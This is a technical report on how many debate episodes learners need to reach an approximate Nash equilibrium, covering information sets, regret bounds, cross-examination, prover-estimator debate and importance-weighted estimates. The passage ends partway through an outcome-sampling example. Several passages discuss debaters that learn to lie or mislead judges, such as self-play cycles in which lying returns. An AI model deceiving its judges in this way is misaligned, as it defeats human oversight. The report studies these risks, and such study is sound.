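# Sample complexity of learning Nash equilibria in debate and other zero-sum imperfect-information games from outcome feedback

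## Debate as a game whose only payoff is the verdict

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems on questions that people cannot settle unaided. Two models argue in front of a judge, the judge names a winner, and training rewards whatever won. Like poker, debate is a game in which two players with opposed interests take turns, possibly without seeing everything, and receive a payoff only at the end. A basic question about such games is how many times two learners must play before no new strategy could do much better against either of them. The number matters for debate because every game uses up a judge's attention, and because the argument that debate is safe applies to players who are already close to their best.

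*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. In the paper's example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this line of attack and reply, not all the merits of both places. It stands in for the whole tree of possible arguments, on the assumption that two strong opponents would each have chosen their best line. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, Irving and colleagues hope that the game rewards honest argument at equilibrium,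 and that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, can get close to an equilibrium.

Irving and colleagues wrote that they knew of no theory "which says why self play should stably converge to optimal play", and they described one way it could fail. Both agents learn to be honest and, with no lies to expose, lose the skill of exposing them. One agent then returns to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes breaks such cycles but is not guaranteed to. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo used a pool, and later versions did not.

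Later theory has mostly assumed that training will succeed. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) relies on "standard methods" that converge to Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes honest play a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the opponent does, and the paper argues that training towards such an equilibrium is much more stable and tractable in practice. If so, that eases the worry of 2018, but it does not establish how many games training would take. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) objects that this whole line of work analyses the game for a judge whom the debaters already know, and that the existence of a winning strategy does not mean a learner can find it.

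### A debate as a tree

An extensive-form game is a game represented as a tree, where each node is a position, each branch is a move, and each leaf is an ending with a payoff. In a very small debate, Alice argues that a city should close a bridge, and Bob argues that it should stay open. Alice makes one argument, about either cost or safety, and Bob gives one rebuttal, aimed at either the cost argument or the safety argument. The tree has four leaves, and at each of them the judge gives a verdict, which ends the debate and is its only payoff. Suppose Alice wins 20% of the time when Bob's rebuttal addresses her argument, and 80% of the time when it addresses the other one.

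If both speak at once, as in one variant that Irving and colleagues consider, Bob has to choose before he knows what Alice said. The positions after "cost" and after "safety" then form an information set, a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. Farina (2024) points out in *Foundations of extensive-form games* that all positions in an information set must offer the same moves, since a player always knows which moves are open. If Alice speaks first and Bob hears her, the two positions fall into separate information sets, and Bob always picks the rebuttal that fits. Alice then wins 20% of debates whatever she does, compared with half when they speak at once and both play well, even though the arguments are the same.

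A player with perfect recall never forgets their own earlier moves and observations. If Alice also makes a closing statement, using either statistics or an anecdote, perfect recall means she still remembers whether she opened on cost or on safety. A model whose input window has dropped the opening does not have perfect recall. Most of the theory assumes perfect recall, and Farina warns that without it the games can be intractable.

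A strategy (or policy) assigns a probability to each available move at each information set. A player could instead draw a complete plan for the game from a probability distribution before the start. Kuhn's theorem states that, under perfect recall, both methods can produce the same distributions over endings. The number of complete plans is exponential in the size of the game tree, so assigning probabilities at each information set gives a much smaller description.

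The expected payoff, however, contains products of Alice's move-by-move probabilities, so it is not linear, or even convex, in them. Suppose Alice opens on cost with probability 0.5 and, having done so, closes with statistics with probability 0.4. Her contribution to the probability of any debate through those two moves is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The sequence form describes her strategy by these products, which makes the expected payoff linear in her strategy when her opponent's is fixed. The entry for "cost, then statistics" is 0.2, and the entries for "cost, then statistics" and "cost, then anecdote" must add up to the 0.5 for "cost".

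For a complete debate z, write x(z) for the product of Alice's move probabilities along z, y(z) for the product of Bob's, and q(z) for the probability that the judge sides with Alice. Alice's overall probability of winning is then

V(x, y) = Σ x(z) · y(z) · q(z), summed over all complete debates z.

With Bob's strategy fixed, this is a weighted sum of Alice's entries, and the same holds for Bob with Alice's strategy fixed. The main theorem below depends on this linearity. The product x(z) · y(z) is the probability that play reaches z, called its reach probability. In games with dice or dealt cards, this probability has a third factor for chance.

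### Equilibrium, and how far away it is

A best response is a strategy that earns as much as possible against the opponent's strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. The bridge debate with simultaneous statements has one equilibrium, in which Alice argues cost half the time and safety half the time, and Bob splits his rebuttals evenly between the two. Irving and colleagues refer to Nash equilibria rather than "optimal play" partly because of simultaneous versions like this one. They add that limited model capacity can make a perfect-information game behave like an imperfect-information game.

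Learners never land exactly on an equilibrium, so the theory needs a distance. The exploitability gap is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response:

gap(x, y) = max over x′ of V(x′, y) − min over y′ of V(x, y′).

The duality gap, also called the NE gap, is zero exactly at equilibrium. Suppose Alice always argues cost while Bob still mixes his rebuttals evenly. She wins half her debates and would gain nothing by changing. Bob could reduce her win rate to 20% by always rebutting cost, so the gap is 0.3. A pair of strategies with a gap of at most ε is an ε-equilibrium. In debate, the gap is measured in probability of winning, so at ε = 0.05 neither debater can improve its win rate by more than five percentage points by changing strategy alone.

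Computing the gap requires a best response to each debater, and finding one in a large game tree is itself a search problem. Some theoretical results avoid this search by assuming a best-response oracle, a procedure that returns a best strategy against any given opponent.

The gap measures only winning. Whether debaters near equilibrium tell the truth depends on what the judge rewards, which Irving and colleagues treat as a separate question from whether practical algorithms can find such play. They hope that near equilibrium both agents still try to be honest and only occasionally miss an argument, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument". A bound on the number of games therefore establishes when training has produced strong debaters, but other evidence is needed to determine whether they are honest.

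### What one verdict reveals

An episode is one complete play of the game. The number of episodes a learner needs depends heavily on what it finds out after each one.

Under full feedback, the learner finds out what every available move would have earned against the opponent's current strategy. Suppose Bob aims at the cost argument 70% of the time. Alice would learn that cost wins 38% of debates against him and safety wins 62%, so she would know to argue safety more often. Under outcome feedback, also called bandit feedback, she learns only what happened on the path played, for example that she argued cost and lost. She cannot tell whether safety would have done better, or whether she lost because cost was a bad choice or because the judge made a mistake.

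The textbook chapter *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria* distinguishes full from partial feedback by whether the learner sees the opponent's action or only the payoff of its own. This distinction doesn't quite fit debate. A transcript usually shows Alice what Bob said, and if she knew how the judge decides, she could work out how her other argument would have fared against the same rebuttal. Because she doesn't know, she can't determine the verdict of a debate that never took place. Full feedback would require the judge to rule on every transcript that Alice could have produced.

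The formal models restrict the players' information further. In *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Kozuno, Munos and colleagues, 2021), the players start without knowing the payoffs, the chance probabilities or the shape of the game tree. In *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2023), each player sees its own information sets, moves and rewards, but not the opponent's moves or the underlying position. Learning is called uncoupled when each player updates from its own moves and payoffs alone, without seeing the opponent's strategy or moves.

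Debate also gives no feedback before the end. Irving and colleagues contrast it with amplification, a related proposal in which a human breaks a question into subquestions and the model gets feedback at each step. They also considered having the judge score individual statements, but saw a difficulty, because an amateur can easily say who won a game of Go and still have no idea which moves were mistakes. With only the verdict, a debater who loses after six statements knows that the six together failed, and has to play again to find out which to change.

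### Counting games

Sample complexity is the number of episodes a learner needs to output an ε-equilibrium with high probability. The guarantee is probabilistic because verdicts and strategies are both random, and an unlucky run of episodes can mislead any method. In *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022) state their results with an explicit failure probability δ, and the number of episodes needed grows only logarithmically in 1/δ.

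The number of episodes an algorithm needs is different from its computing time. The algorithm of Kozuno and colleagues updates a strategy only at the information sets that the last episode visited, so for a player who makes H moves with A options each, an update takes a number of steps proportional to H × A, however large the tree is. An algorithm with such fast updates can still need a vast number of episodes, while other methods learn more from each game by doing heavy computation.

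Training iterations are a third quantity, easily confused with games played. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard family of algorithms for poker-like games, keeps a small learner at every information set. In its basic form, as Bai and colleagues note, each iteration traverses the entire game tree. For a computer that knows the rules of poker, a thousand iterations may be a modest run. For a debate with an unknown judge, the first iteration could not start until somebody had judged every possible transcript, several times each because verdicts are noisy. Published rates therefore need to be compared with care. Kozuno and colleagues list full-feedback methods whose gap shrinks like 1/T, where T counts passes over a known game, and outcome-feedback methods whose gap shrinks like 1/√T, where T counts games played.

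In language-model training, gradient steps also differ from episodes. One step usually averages over a batch of debates, so ten thousand steps may involve millions of episodes. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates, which would make episodes easier to obtain than human verdicts. Sample complexity counts every episode, whether a human or a model judges it.

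### From low regret to equilibrium

Most of the proofs in this field never reason about equilibrium directly. They bound regret: the difference between what the best fixed strategy would have earned over all episodes and what the learner earned. Let Alice and Bob use strategies xₜ and yₜ in episode t, for T episodes. Their regrets are

R(Alice) = max over x of Σₜ [V(x, yₜ) − V(xₜ, yₜ)]

R(Bob) = max over y of Σₜ [V(xₜ, yₜ) − V(xₜ, y)].

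Add the two. What Alice earned enters once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, because the game is zero-sum, and it cancels. What remains is

R(Alice) + R(Bob) = max over x of Σₜ V(x, yₜ) − min over y of Σₜ V(xₜ, y).

Now use the linearity of the sequence form. The sum of V(x, yₜ) over all episodes equals T times V(x, ȳ), where ȳ is the average of Bob's strategies, and likewise for Alice's average x̄. Dividing by T gives

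[R(Alice) + R(Bob)] / T = max over x of V(x, ȳ) − min over y of V(x̄, y) = gap(x̄, ȳ).

The exploitability gap of the average policies equals the debaters' summed regret divided by the number of episodes, T. Farina (2024) gives a short proof in *Learning in games*, and Kozuno and colleagues, who also prove it, call it a folklore theorem. Suppose each debater keeps its regret below C√T, where the constant C captures all dependence on the game's size and structure. Then the gap is at most 2C/√T, and 4C²/ε² episodes are enough for an ε-equilibrium, so halving ε quadruples the number of debates.

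Strategies have to be averaged in sequence form, because averaging them move by move gives the wrong answer. Suppose that in the first of two episodes, Alice's strategy was to open on cost and then always close with statistics. In the second, her strategy was to open on safety, but it also specified closing with an anecdote if she had opened on cost. Averaging the closing probabilities after "cost" gives an even split between statistics and anecdote, even though she opened on cost only in the first episode, when she closed with statistics. The sequence-form average opens on cost half the time and then always closes with statistics. To recover the move probabilities, Kozuno and colleagues weight each episode's choice at an information set by the probability with which the player's own earlier moves led there.

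Regret in this theorem compares true winning probabilities, including those of arguments that nobody made. A debater who sees only verdicts cannot calculate this regret and has to work from estimates. The theorem holds however the learners do this. Each learner only has to keep its own regret low, and many algorithms guarantee that against any opponent, including one who is learning at the same time.

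The theorem is older than AI debate; Lechner and colleagues trace the convergence of averaged play to papers from 1999 and 2000. In their 2018 remark about stability, Irving and colleagues were asking about a theory that was still missing, one for neural networks that train by gradient descent and settle down. The theorem concerns the average policy, which is the average of all strategies used during training. It doesn't cover the last iterate, which is the strategy in use at the end. In the bridge debate, Alice can drift towards cost, Bob towards rebutting cost, Alice towards safety, and so on indefinitely, while both averages approach the even split.

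Low regret limits the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared. If some fixed strategy refutes lies whenever they appear and gives up no payoff against an honest opponent, then every debate a learner loses because it has forgotten how to refute a lie adds to its regret. If the learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of debates T, the share of debates it loses this way shrinks to zero as T grows. It is hard to establish whether a given training method has low regret.

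### The running example

The rest of this report uses one stylised debate to compare results. Alice and Bob each speak d times, choosing one of A possible arguments at each turn. After the last statement, the judge gives a single verdict. Alice wins with probability q(z), where z is the whole transcript, and otherwise Bob wins. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0, and subtracting 1/2 from each payoff makes the game zero-sum. The debaters do not know q, which is the same in every episode, and the noise in each verdict is independent of the noise in the others. The bridge debate, without the closing statement, is the case A = 2, d = 1. The number of information sets depends heavily on how much each debater sees of the other's statements, which can vary.

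Learners in the basic version use a tabular method, which stores separate numbers for every information set and has no built-in assumption that similar arguments tend to have similar results. The alternative is function approximation, in which a model such as a neural network applies what it learns from one position to others.

Noise in the verdicts is enough to make learning require many samples. If the debaters replayed one transcript 400 times to measure q(z), the observed win rate would still have a margin of error of about five percentage points, and halving that margin would take 1,600 verdicts in total. These counts are for a single transcript, and the number of transcripts grows exponentially with d.

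The verdict does not have to be binary. Irving and colleagues discuss a judge who awards a score between −1 and 1, partly because a bare win or loss encourages a debater who is behind to gamble, possibly by misleading. Lechner and colleagues use binary verdicts throughout, and so does the running example. The running example also resembles one of the worst-case games behind Fiegel and colleagues' lower bound, in which the learner makes H moves in a row and then receives a single reward that depends on all of them.

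The example replays a single question, whereas real training draws a different question for almost every debate. One can add this to the tree as an opening chance move, but a tabular learner would then have to start from nothing on each question. Lechner and colleagues build their model around changing questions. A new question arrives each round, the debaters receive one verdict on it and never see the true answer, and success means proposing few wrong answers over time. Doing well by this measure need not mean having a small exploitability gap, or vice versa.

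The model also leaves out free text. In the 2018 proposal, a statement can be any sentence of moderate length, so A has no sensible value, and any result that grows with A must be replaced by one that uses similarities between arguments. The answers that debaters state at the outset are easier to include, because they can be treated as part of the first argument.

Finally, the judge in the example never changes. Human judges tire, differ from one another and learn from experience, and developers may retrain a model judge while the debaters are training. Each change alters q, and therefore the game whose equilibrium the debaters are supposed to approach. A fixed bias is easier to handle mathematically but causes more trouble in practice. If the judge reliably prefers anecdotes to statistics, that preference is part of q, and the learners will converge on anecdotes.

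## What the debaters can see, and how fast the game grows

The running example doesn't specify how much of each other's arguments Alice and Bob hear. A tabular learner has to find out how good each move is at each information set, so the number of pairs of information set and move, summed over both players, measures how much there is to learn. Changing who hears what can change this number several hundredfold, even if the arguments, transcripts and judge stay the same.

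### Counting the running example

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns and each hears everything the other says. There is one position before the first statement, A positions after it, A² after the second, and so on. Each position is its own information set with A moves, so the 2d statements give a total of

A + A² + … + A^(2d) = A(A^(2d) − 1)/(A − 1)

information-set actions. With A = 10 and d = 3 that is 1,111,110. Bob's share is 1,010,100, ten times Alice's, because he speaks last and needs a reply ready for every possible exchange of five statements.

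If neither debater hears the other, each knows only their own earlier arguments. Alice has one information set for her opening, 10 for her second statement and 100 for her third. With 10 actions at each, she has 1,110 information-set actions. Bob has the same number, for a total of 2,220. The general formula is 2A(A^d − 1)/(A − 1). The exponent is d, compared with 2d when the debaters hear each other.

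In an intermediate arrangement, both debaters speak at once in each round and hear each other before the next round. This gives 2A(A^(2d) − 1)/(A² − 1), or 202,020.

| What a debater has heard before speaking | d = 3 | d = 4 | Always a pure equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every earlier statement, in alternating turns | 1,111,110 | 111,111,110 | Yes |
| Every earlier round, with both speaking at once | 202,020 | 20,202,020 | No |
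| Nothing from the other debater | 2,220 | 22,220 | No |

A pure strategy picks one move at each information set with certainty. When the debaters alternate and see each other's statements, one can find a pure equilibrium by working backwards. The first step is to find Bob's best final reply in each of the 100,000 positions where he might give it, then Alice's best third statement given those replies, and so on. A debater gains nothing by being unpredictable here, because the opponent hears each choice before answering it. When a debater has to choose without hearing the opponent's current argument, as in the simultaneous bridge debate, being predictable can put them at a disadvantage.

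All three versions have the same million transcripts. The hidden version is 500 times smaller only because its players have fewer situations to tell apart, and a solution to it does not solve the visible version. In the bridge debate, the even mix is an equilibrium when both speak at once. Once Bob can hear Alice, the same mix has a gap of 0.3, because he could always rebut the argument she made. Bob cannot learn to do this by training on the hidden game, and the case for debate depends on debaters hearing each other's lies and refuting them.

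### Visible arguments after simultaneous answers

The basic protocol of Irving and colleagues belongs in the first row of the table, except for its opening answers. They suggested simultaneous statements to remove any advantage from speaking first or last, but warned that this might make the game noisier or harder to learn. They also proposed letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier steps, which would bring a game between models of limited capacity closer to perfect information.

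Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, formally model debate as a two-phase game. The debaters choose their answers simultaneously, then take turns making arguments that both can hear. Once the answers are public, the argument phase is a perfect-information game with a fixed value under best play. The first phase can therefore be treated as a one-shot simultaneous game with a payoff for each pair of answers.

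They work this out for what they call feature debates. The world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for the value of some function of them. Each debater answers with a number, and they then take turns revealing features, which they cannot lie about. The judge updates an estimate by Bayes' rule. The debater whose answer is closer to the final estimate wins by the difference between the two answers' distances from it. Speaking last is an advantage, so the final estimate is lower when the debater arguing for the lower number speaks second, and higher when the other one does. If a coin decides who speaks first, every answer between these two estimates is optimal, and both debaters can use pure strategies.

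With a fixed speaking order, the second speaker has to randomise. In the extreme case where whoever speaks last can swing the judge all the way to 0 or to 1, the second speaker's payoff is the distance between the two answers. If the second speaker always answered 1, the first would answer 1 as well and lose nothing. The second speaker therefore has to choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the first can always answer 1/2. So simultaneous answers can require randomising even when every later argument is visible, and whether they do may depend on a detail such as who speaks first.

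In feature debates, the game tree can also have many more leaves than there are distinct outcomes. With ten features and three statements per debater, the debaters can reveal six features in 151,200 different sequences, but the judge's estimate depends only on which six they revealed, and there are just 210 such sets. A tabular learner without this information treats each sequence as a separate case.

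### Cross-examining a copy

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran debates between people on physics puzzles and found that dishonest debaters exploited ambiguity. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air, and the dishonest debater switched between the two depending on the objection. Their remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may put a short question to a copy of the opponent taken just after some earlier statement. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't tailor its answer to the current line of attack. The questioner may do this about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

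This rule breaks perfect recall if the copy counts as the same player. Suppose Alice opens by discussing cost and closes with either statistics or an anecdote, and Bob then asks the copy of Alice from her opening whether "cost" includes repairs. The copy cannot tell which closing statement Alice made. Two positions that follow different moves by Alice are therefore in the same information set, which perfect recall forbids.

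Repeating the question makes matters worse, because the same information set then comes up several times in one debate. Game theorists call this absentmindedness, and it undermines the argument that leads from low regret to equilibrium. Alice never contradicts herself if she always answers "yes" or always answers "no". But if we average these two strategies, each copy of Alice independently answers "yes" half the time, so two copies contradict each other in half of all debates. If p is the probability of "yes", the chance of a contradiction is 2p(1 − p). Because this is not linear in p, the proof in the previous section can no longer replace the average payoff of many strategies with the payoff of their average.

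An equilibrium may not exist. Barnes and colleagues suspected this and illustrated it with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. Teammates must play the same move or lose, and they cannot coordinate in secret. A team that randomises risks a mismatch, so it does better to choose whichever single move is best against the other team, but the other team can then beat that move. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) includes another two-player zero-sum game with no equilibrium when players randomise separately at each information set.

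According to *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016), counterfactual regret minimisation can converge to incorrect strategies in zero-sum games with imperfect recall. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that deciding whether an equilibrium exists is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The proof covers two-player zero-sum games in which one player has perfect recall and the other can meet the same information set up to four times in one play. Ten repetitions of a question exceed that number. However, this is a worst-case result, and cross-examination might produce easier games.

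There are ways around the problem, but each has a drawback. If the copies share a secret random seed, they can all follow one randomly chosen plan. An equilibrium then exists again, because the number of plans is finite, but the players must again choose among exponentially many complete plans. Alternatively, Alice could write down her answers to every permitted question in advance. This restores perfect recall, but with just 20 yes-or-no questions she has 2^20, or about a million, answer sheets to choose from. One could also treat each copy as a separate player, but then the game has more than two players. Bounds that assume perfect recall do not cover cross-examination in its original form.

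### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the prover, Alice, answers the question and splits her case into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each subclaim. Alice sees these probabilities, picks a subclaim for the next round, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. If Bob gave it a probability of 0.6 and Alice called that too low, she gains 0.4 when the human finds the claim true and loses 0.6 when the human finds it false.

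Earlier rounds also have payoffs, which depend on whether Bob's probability for a claim is consistent with his probabilities for its subclaims. The debaters therefore get more feedback than in the running example, although only the last payoff needs a human.

The protocol limits what each player's move can depend on. Bob's estimates can depend only on the original question and the current subclaims, and Alice's objection only on the question, the current claim and Bob's probability for it. In the last round, the protocol queries Alice for the evidence that the human will judge, giving her no other debate context. As in cross-examination, she answers without remembering what she has just argued, so the game tree lacks perfect recall. The paper's proofs avoid this problem because each player chooses a complete strategy, represented as a single function, from a finite set. A tabular learner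 can't avoid it this way, and would also have to handle Bob's choice from a continuum of probabilities.

The equilibrium result is about pure strategies but is weaker than a pure Nash equilibrium. If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, one fixed honest strategy guarantees her a positive expected payoff against any Bob. Stability, with parameter ρ, means that if each subclaim is wrong with at most a small probability p, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρp. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem that three of its authors later fixed. Bob's strategy has to fit a particular Alice. The proof constructs it through repeated play against her, so it uses a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice commits first.

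Honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d now counts levels of decomposition. The paper gives an example with ρ = 4, in which a conclusion depends on whether most scientific studies support it, and two thirds do. With three levels, her guaranteed payoff is 1/256. The theorem then ensures that she answers correctly more than 75% of the time only if the players are within about 0.0002 of equilibrium. If the number of debates grows with the inverse square of the required precision, reaching this precision takes roughly 65,000 times as many debates as reaching 0.05. A later section covers experiments on how well such training works with real models.

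### Finding the winner when verdicts have no noise

If the debaters see each other's arguments and the judge never errs at random, each transcript has a definite winner, which a single verdict reveals. Suppose a developer wants to know who wins under best play and can choose which transcripts to have judged. The game tree has N = A^(2d) leaves, one for each transcript.

Even a developer who guesses perfectly needs √N verdicts. To prove that Alice can win, the developer needs to examine only one good statement at each of her turns, but must cover every reply Bob could make. In the running example, that takes 1,000 transcripts out of a million. These transcripts also yield an equilibrium, because Bob loses whatever he does, so Alice's winning strategy is in equilibrium with any strategy of his.

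A deterministic procedure needs all N verdicts in the worst case. An adversary could choose each verdict only when the procedure asks for it. At each position, the adversary can make every statement fail except the last one the procedure finishes checking, so the result remains undecided until the final transcript.

Checking moves in random order helps. Take a binary tree, and let W(h) be the expected number of verdicts needed, at worst, when h statements remain and the debater about to speak can force a win. Let L(h) be the number when that debater can't. Confirming a loss means checking both moves, each of which leads to a position that the opponent can win:

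L(h) = 2W(h − 1).

Confirming a win takes only one good move. In the worst case there is exactly one, and a random order tries the bad move first half the time:

W(h) = L(h − 1) + ½W(h − 1).

Together these equations show that the count grows by a factor of (1 + √33)/4, about 1.686, with each statement instead of 2, for a total of about N^0.753 verdicts. Michael Saks and Avi Wigderson proved in *Probabilistic Boolean Decision Trees and the Complexity of Evaluating Game Trees* (1986) that no randomised procedure that always gives the right answer can improve on this rate.

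The number of verdicts needed still grows exponentially with the length of the debate. With two arguments per turn and ten statements per debater, the procedure needs about 35,000 verdicts out of a million. With the running example's ten arguments per turn and three statements per debater, it needs an average of up to 80,000 out of a million, by the same reasoning. One more statement per debater multiplies that bound by about 38 and the number of transcripts by 100.

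These figures also limit what learners can achieve from play. Once learners have two strategies close to equilibrium, they can find out who wins under optimal play by running a few more debates, because Alice will win nearly all of them or nearly none. Miklos Santha later showed that tolerating a small, fixed chance of error saves only a constant factor. Learners who see one noiseless verdict per episode therefore cannot, in general, beat the N^0.753 rate on binary trees. Noisy verdicts need a separate analysis, which appears with the easier classes of games.

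### What computational complexity leaves out

The best-known theoretical result about debate concerns a different quantity, the difficulty of the questions that a judge with limited computing power can settle with the debaters' help. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without debate, the judge can decide the problems in P. With one statement from Alice, it can decide the problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. With polynomially many visible, alternating statements, it can decide the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

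Their example is a debate over how many primes lie below 2^n. Alice gives a count for the whole range and for its lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob picks one to challenge. They keep halving until a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The debate takes about n rounds, although the range contains 2^n numbers. It works because Bob hears Alice's counts before choosing a half.

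Hidden information can make games harder to solve. In *The Complexity of Two-Player Games of Incomplete Information* (1984), John Reif studied games whose positions have short descriptions but whose play can be very long. Deciding whether a player can force a win in these games takes exponential time when everything is visible, and Reif showed that it can take doubly exponential time when the opponent has private information. Debates have a length limit, so they are closer to refereed games, in which a polynomial-time referee questions two opposed players in private. Work by Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo and by Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian implies that, with polynomially many rounds, the referee can settle exactly the problems solvable in exponential time. Cross-examination extends this to problems in NEXP, where even a proof of the answer may be exponentially long. In *An alignment safety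 case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) cite this result for debaters with unlimited computing power, but consider it unclear whether debate works when that power is limited.

*The Complexity of Two-Person Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (Koller and Megiddo, 1992) shows that a computer given the whole game tree can find optimal strategies in time polynomial in the size of the tree, even with hidden information, provided both players have perfect recall. Without perfect recall, the problem is NP-hard. Hidden moves alone therefore do not make a small game intractable, but a debate's tree grows exponentially with the length of the debate.

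*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for essentially every problem debate can settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the input. Alice writes out the value at every gate of a circuit that computes the answer, and Bob points to one gate that he says is wrong. For a circuit of 1,024 gates, the judge reads ten bits to find the gate and three more to check it. But Alice's opening now consists of 1,024 binary choices, which makes the game tree far larger, with 2^1024 possible openings.

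None of these results gives the number of episodes needed for learning, because their players already know the judge's rule. Suppose the judge sides with Alice only if her statement matches a secret string of n bits. The rule is trivial to compute, and Alice would win her first debate if she knew it, but if she sees only verdicts, she has to try about half of the 2^n strings on average. Conversely, Go with a limit on the number of turns is one of Irving and colleagues' PSPACE examples, yet a player with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from the rules without playing any games.

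## Estimating unplayed arguments from a single verdict

Suppose Alice makes three arguments, choosing each from ten options, and loses. Neither debater hears the other, so she has 1,000 possible lines of argument, and the judge has ruled on one of them once. To improve, she needs to estimate how each of the 1,000 would have done against Bob's current strategy, and how much each of her three choices contributed to the loss. A statistical correction called importance weighting provides both estimates, but they are very noisy.

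### Dividing by the probability of playing

Let L be 1 if Alice loses the debate and 0 if she wins. Write s for one of her complete lines of argument, including anything she heard from Bob on the way, and x(s) for the product of her own move probabilities along it. Her chance of losing is then

1 − V(x, y) = Σ x(s) · ℓ(s), where ℓ(s) = Σ y(z) · (1 − q(z)), summed over the complete debates z that contain s.

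If the debaters cannot hear each other, ℓ(s) is simply the probability that line s loses to Bob's current strategy. Alice wants to know ℓ(s) for every s. After each debate she sets

ℓ̂(s) = L / x(s) if she played s, and ℓ̂(s) = 0 otherwise.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. The probability that the debate follows z and Alice loses is x(s) · y(z) · (1 − q(z)). Summing over all debates that contain s gives x(s) · ℓ(s), the probability that she plays s and loses. In that event the estimate is 1/x(s), and otherwise it is zero, so its mean is x(s) · ℓ(s) / x(s) = ℓ(s). This requires x(s) to be positive, because Alice learns nothing about a line she never plays. She can compute the estimate without knowing Bob's probabilities, since they affect it only through how often his replies come up.

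In the bridge debate, suppose Alice chooses each of her two arguments half the time and Bob aims at the cost argument 70% of the time, so that she loses 62% of the debates in which she argues cost. Her estimate of the loss from arguing cost is 2 in 31% of all debates and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.62.

The noise grows quickly with the length of the debate. If Alice plays uniformly, each line has probability 1/A^d, so the estimate equals A^d with probability ℓ(s)/A^d. Its mean square is A^d · ℓ(s), and its variance is

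A^d · ℓ(s) − ℓ(s)².

For A = 10, d = 3 and a line that loses half the time, this variance is 499.75, which gives a standard deviation of about 22. A single verdict from playing that line directly would have a variance of 0.25. Replaying one line 400 times gives a precision of about five percentage points. Importance weighting needs about 800,000 debates to match that, though those debates provide estimates for all 1,000 lines at once. One more argument per debater multiplies the number of debates needed by ten.

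Early arguments are easier to assess. To estimate the loss from an opening, Alice averages the estimates for all its continuations, weighted by her current probabilities of choosing them. The later probabilities cancel, leaving L divided by the probability of the opening alone. With ten equally likely openings, the variance is only 4.75. But the estimate is for the opening followed by her current play, so a strong opening can look mediocre if she still chooses her closing arguments at random.

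If Alice hears Bob's replies, ℓ(s) also contains the probability that he makes them. When Bob plays uniformly, any particular pair of replies before her third statement has probability 1/100, and measuring her losing rate there to within five percentage points takes about 80 million debates. She rarely needs that much precision, because a mistake in a situation that Bob brings about in one debate out of a hundred lowers her overall win rate by at most one percentage point.

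### Counterfactual regret and outcome sampling

Counterfactual regret minimisation uses the same weighting. The counterfactual value of an information set is the payoff Alice gets from there on, multiplied by the probability that Bob's moves and chance allow play to reach it. It leaves out her own earlier probabilities, as if she had tried to get there. The counterfactual regret of an argument is the extra value she would have gained by always choosing it at that information set. Martin Zinkevich and colleagues proved in 2007 that a player's total regret is at most the sum, over information sets, of the largest counterfactual regret at each, counting negative ones as zero. This bound justifies running a separate learner at every information set. The learner is usually regret matching, which plays each argument with probability proportional to its accumulated regret, counting negative totals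 as zero, and plays uniformly if no total is positive.

*Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues, 2009) avoids traversing the whole tree by replacing the exact values with sampled ones that are correct on average. Outcome sampling, the variant that samples least per update, uses one complete play. In the bridge debate with a closing statement, for example, Alice currently opens on cost with probability 0.5 and then closes with statistics with probability 0.4. She scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

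1. Alice adds exploration. At each turn she picks an argument at random with probability 0.6 and otherwise follows her current strategy. She still opens on cost with probability 0.5, but now closes with statistics with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46.
2. She plays one debate against Bob's current strategy. Suppose she argues cost, closes with statistics and wins. She had a 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23 chance of playing this line, so the win gets a weight of 1/0.23, or 4.35.
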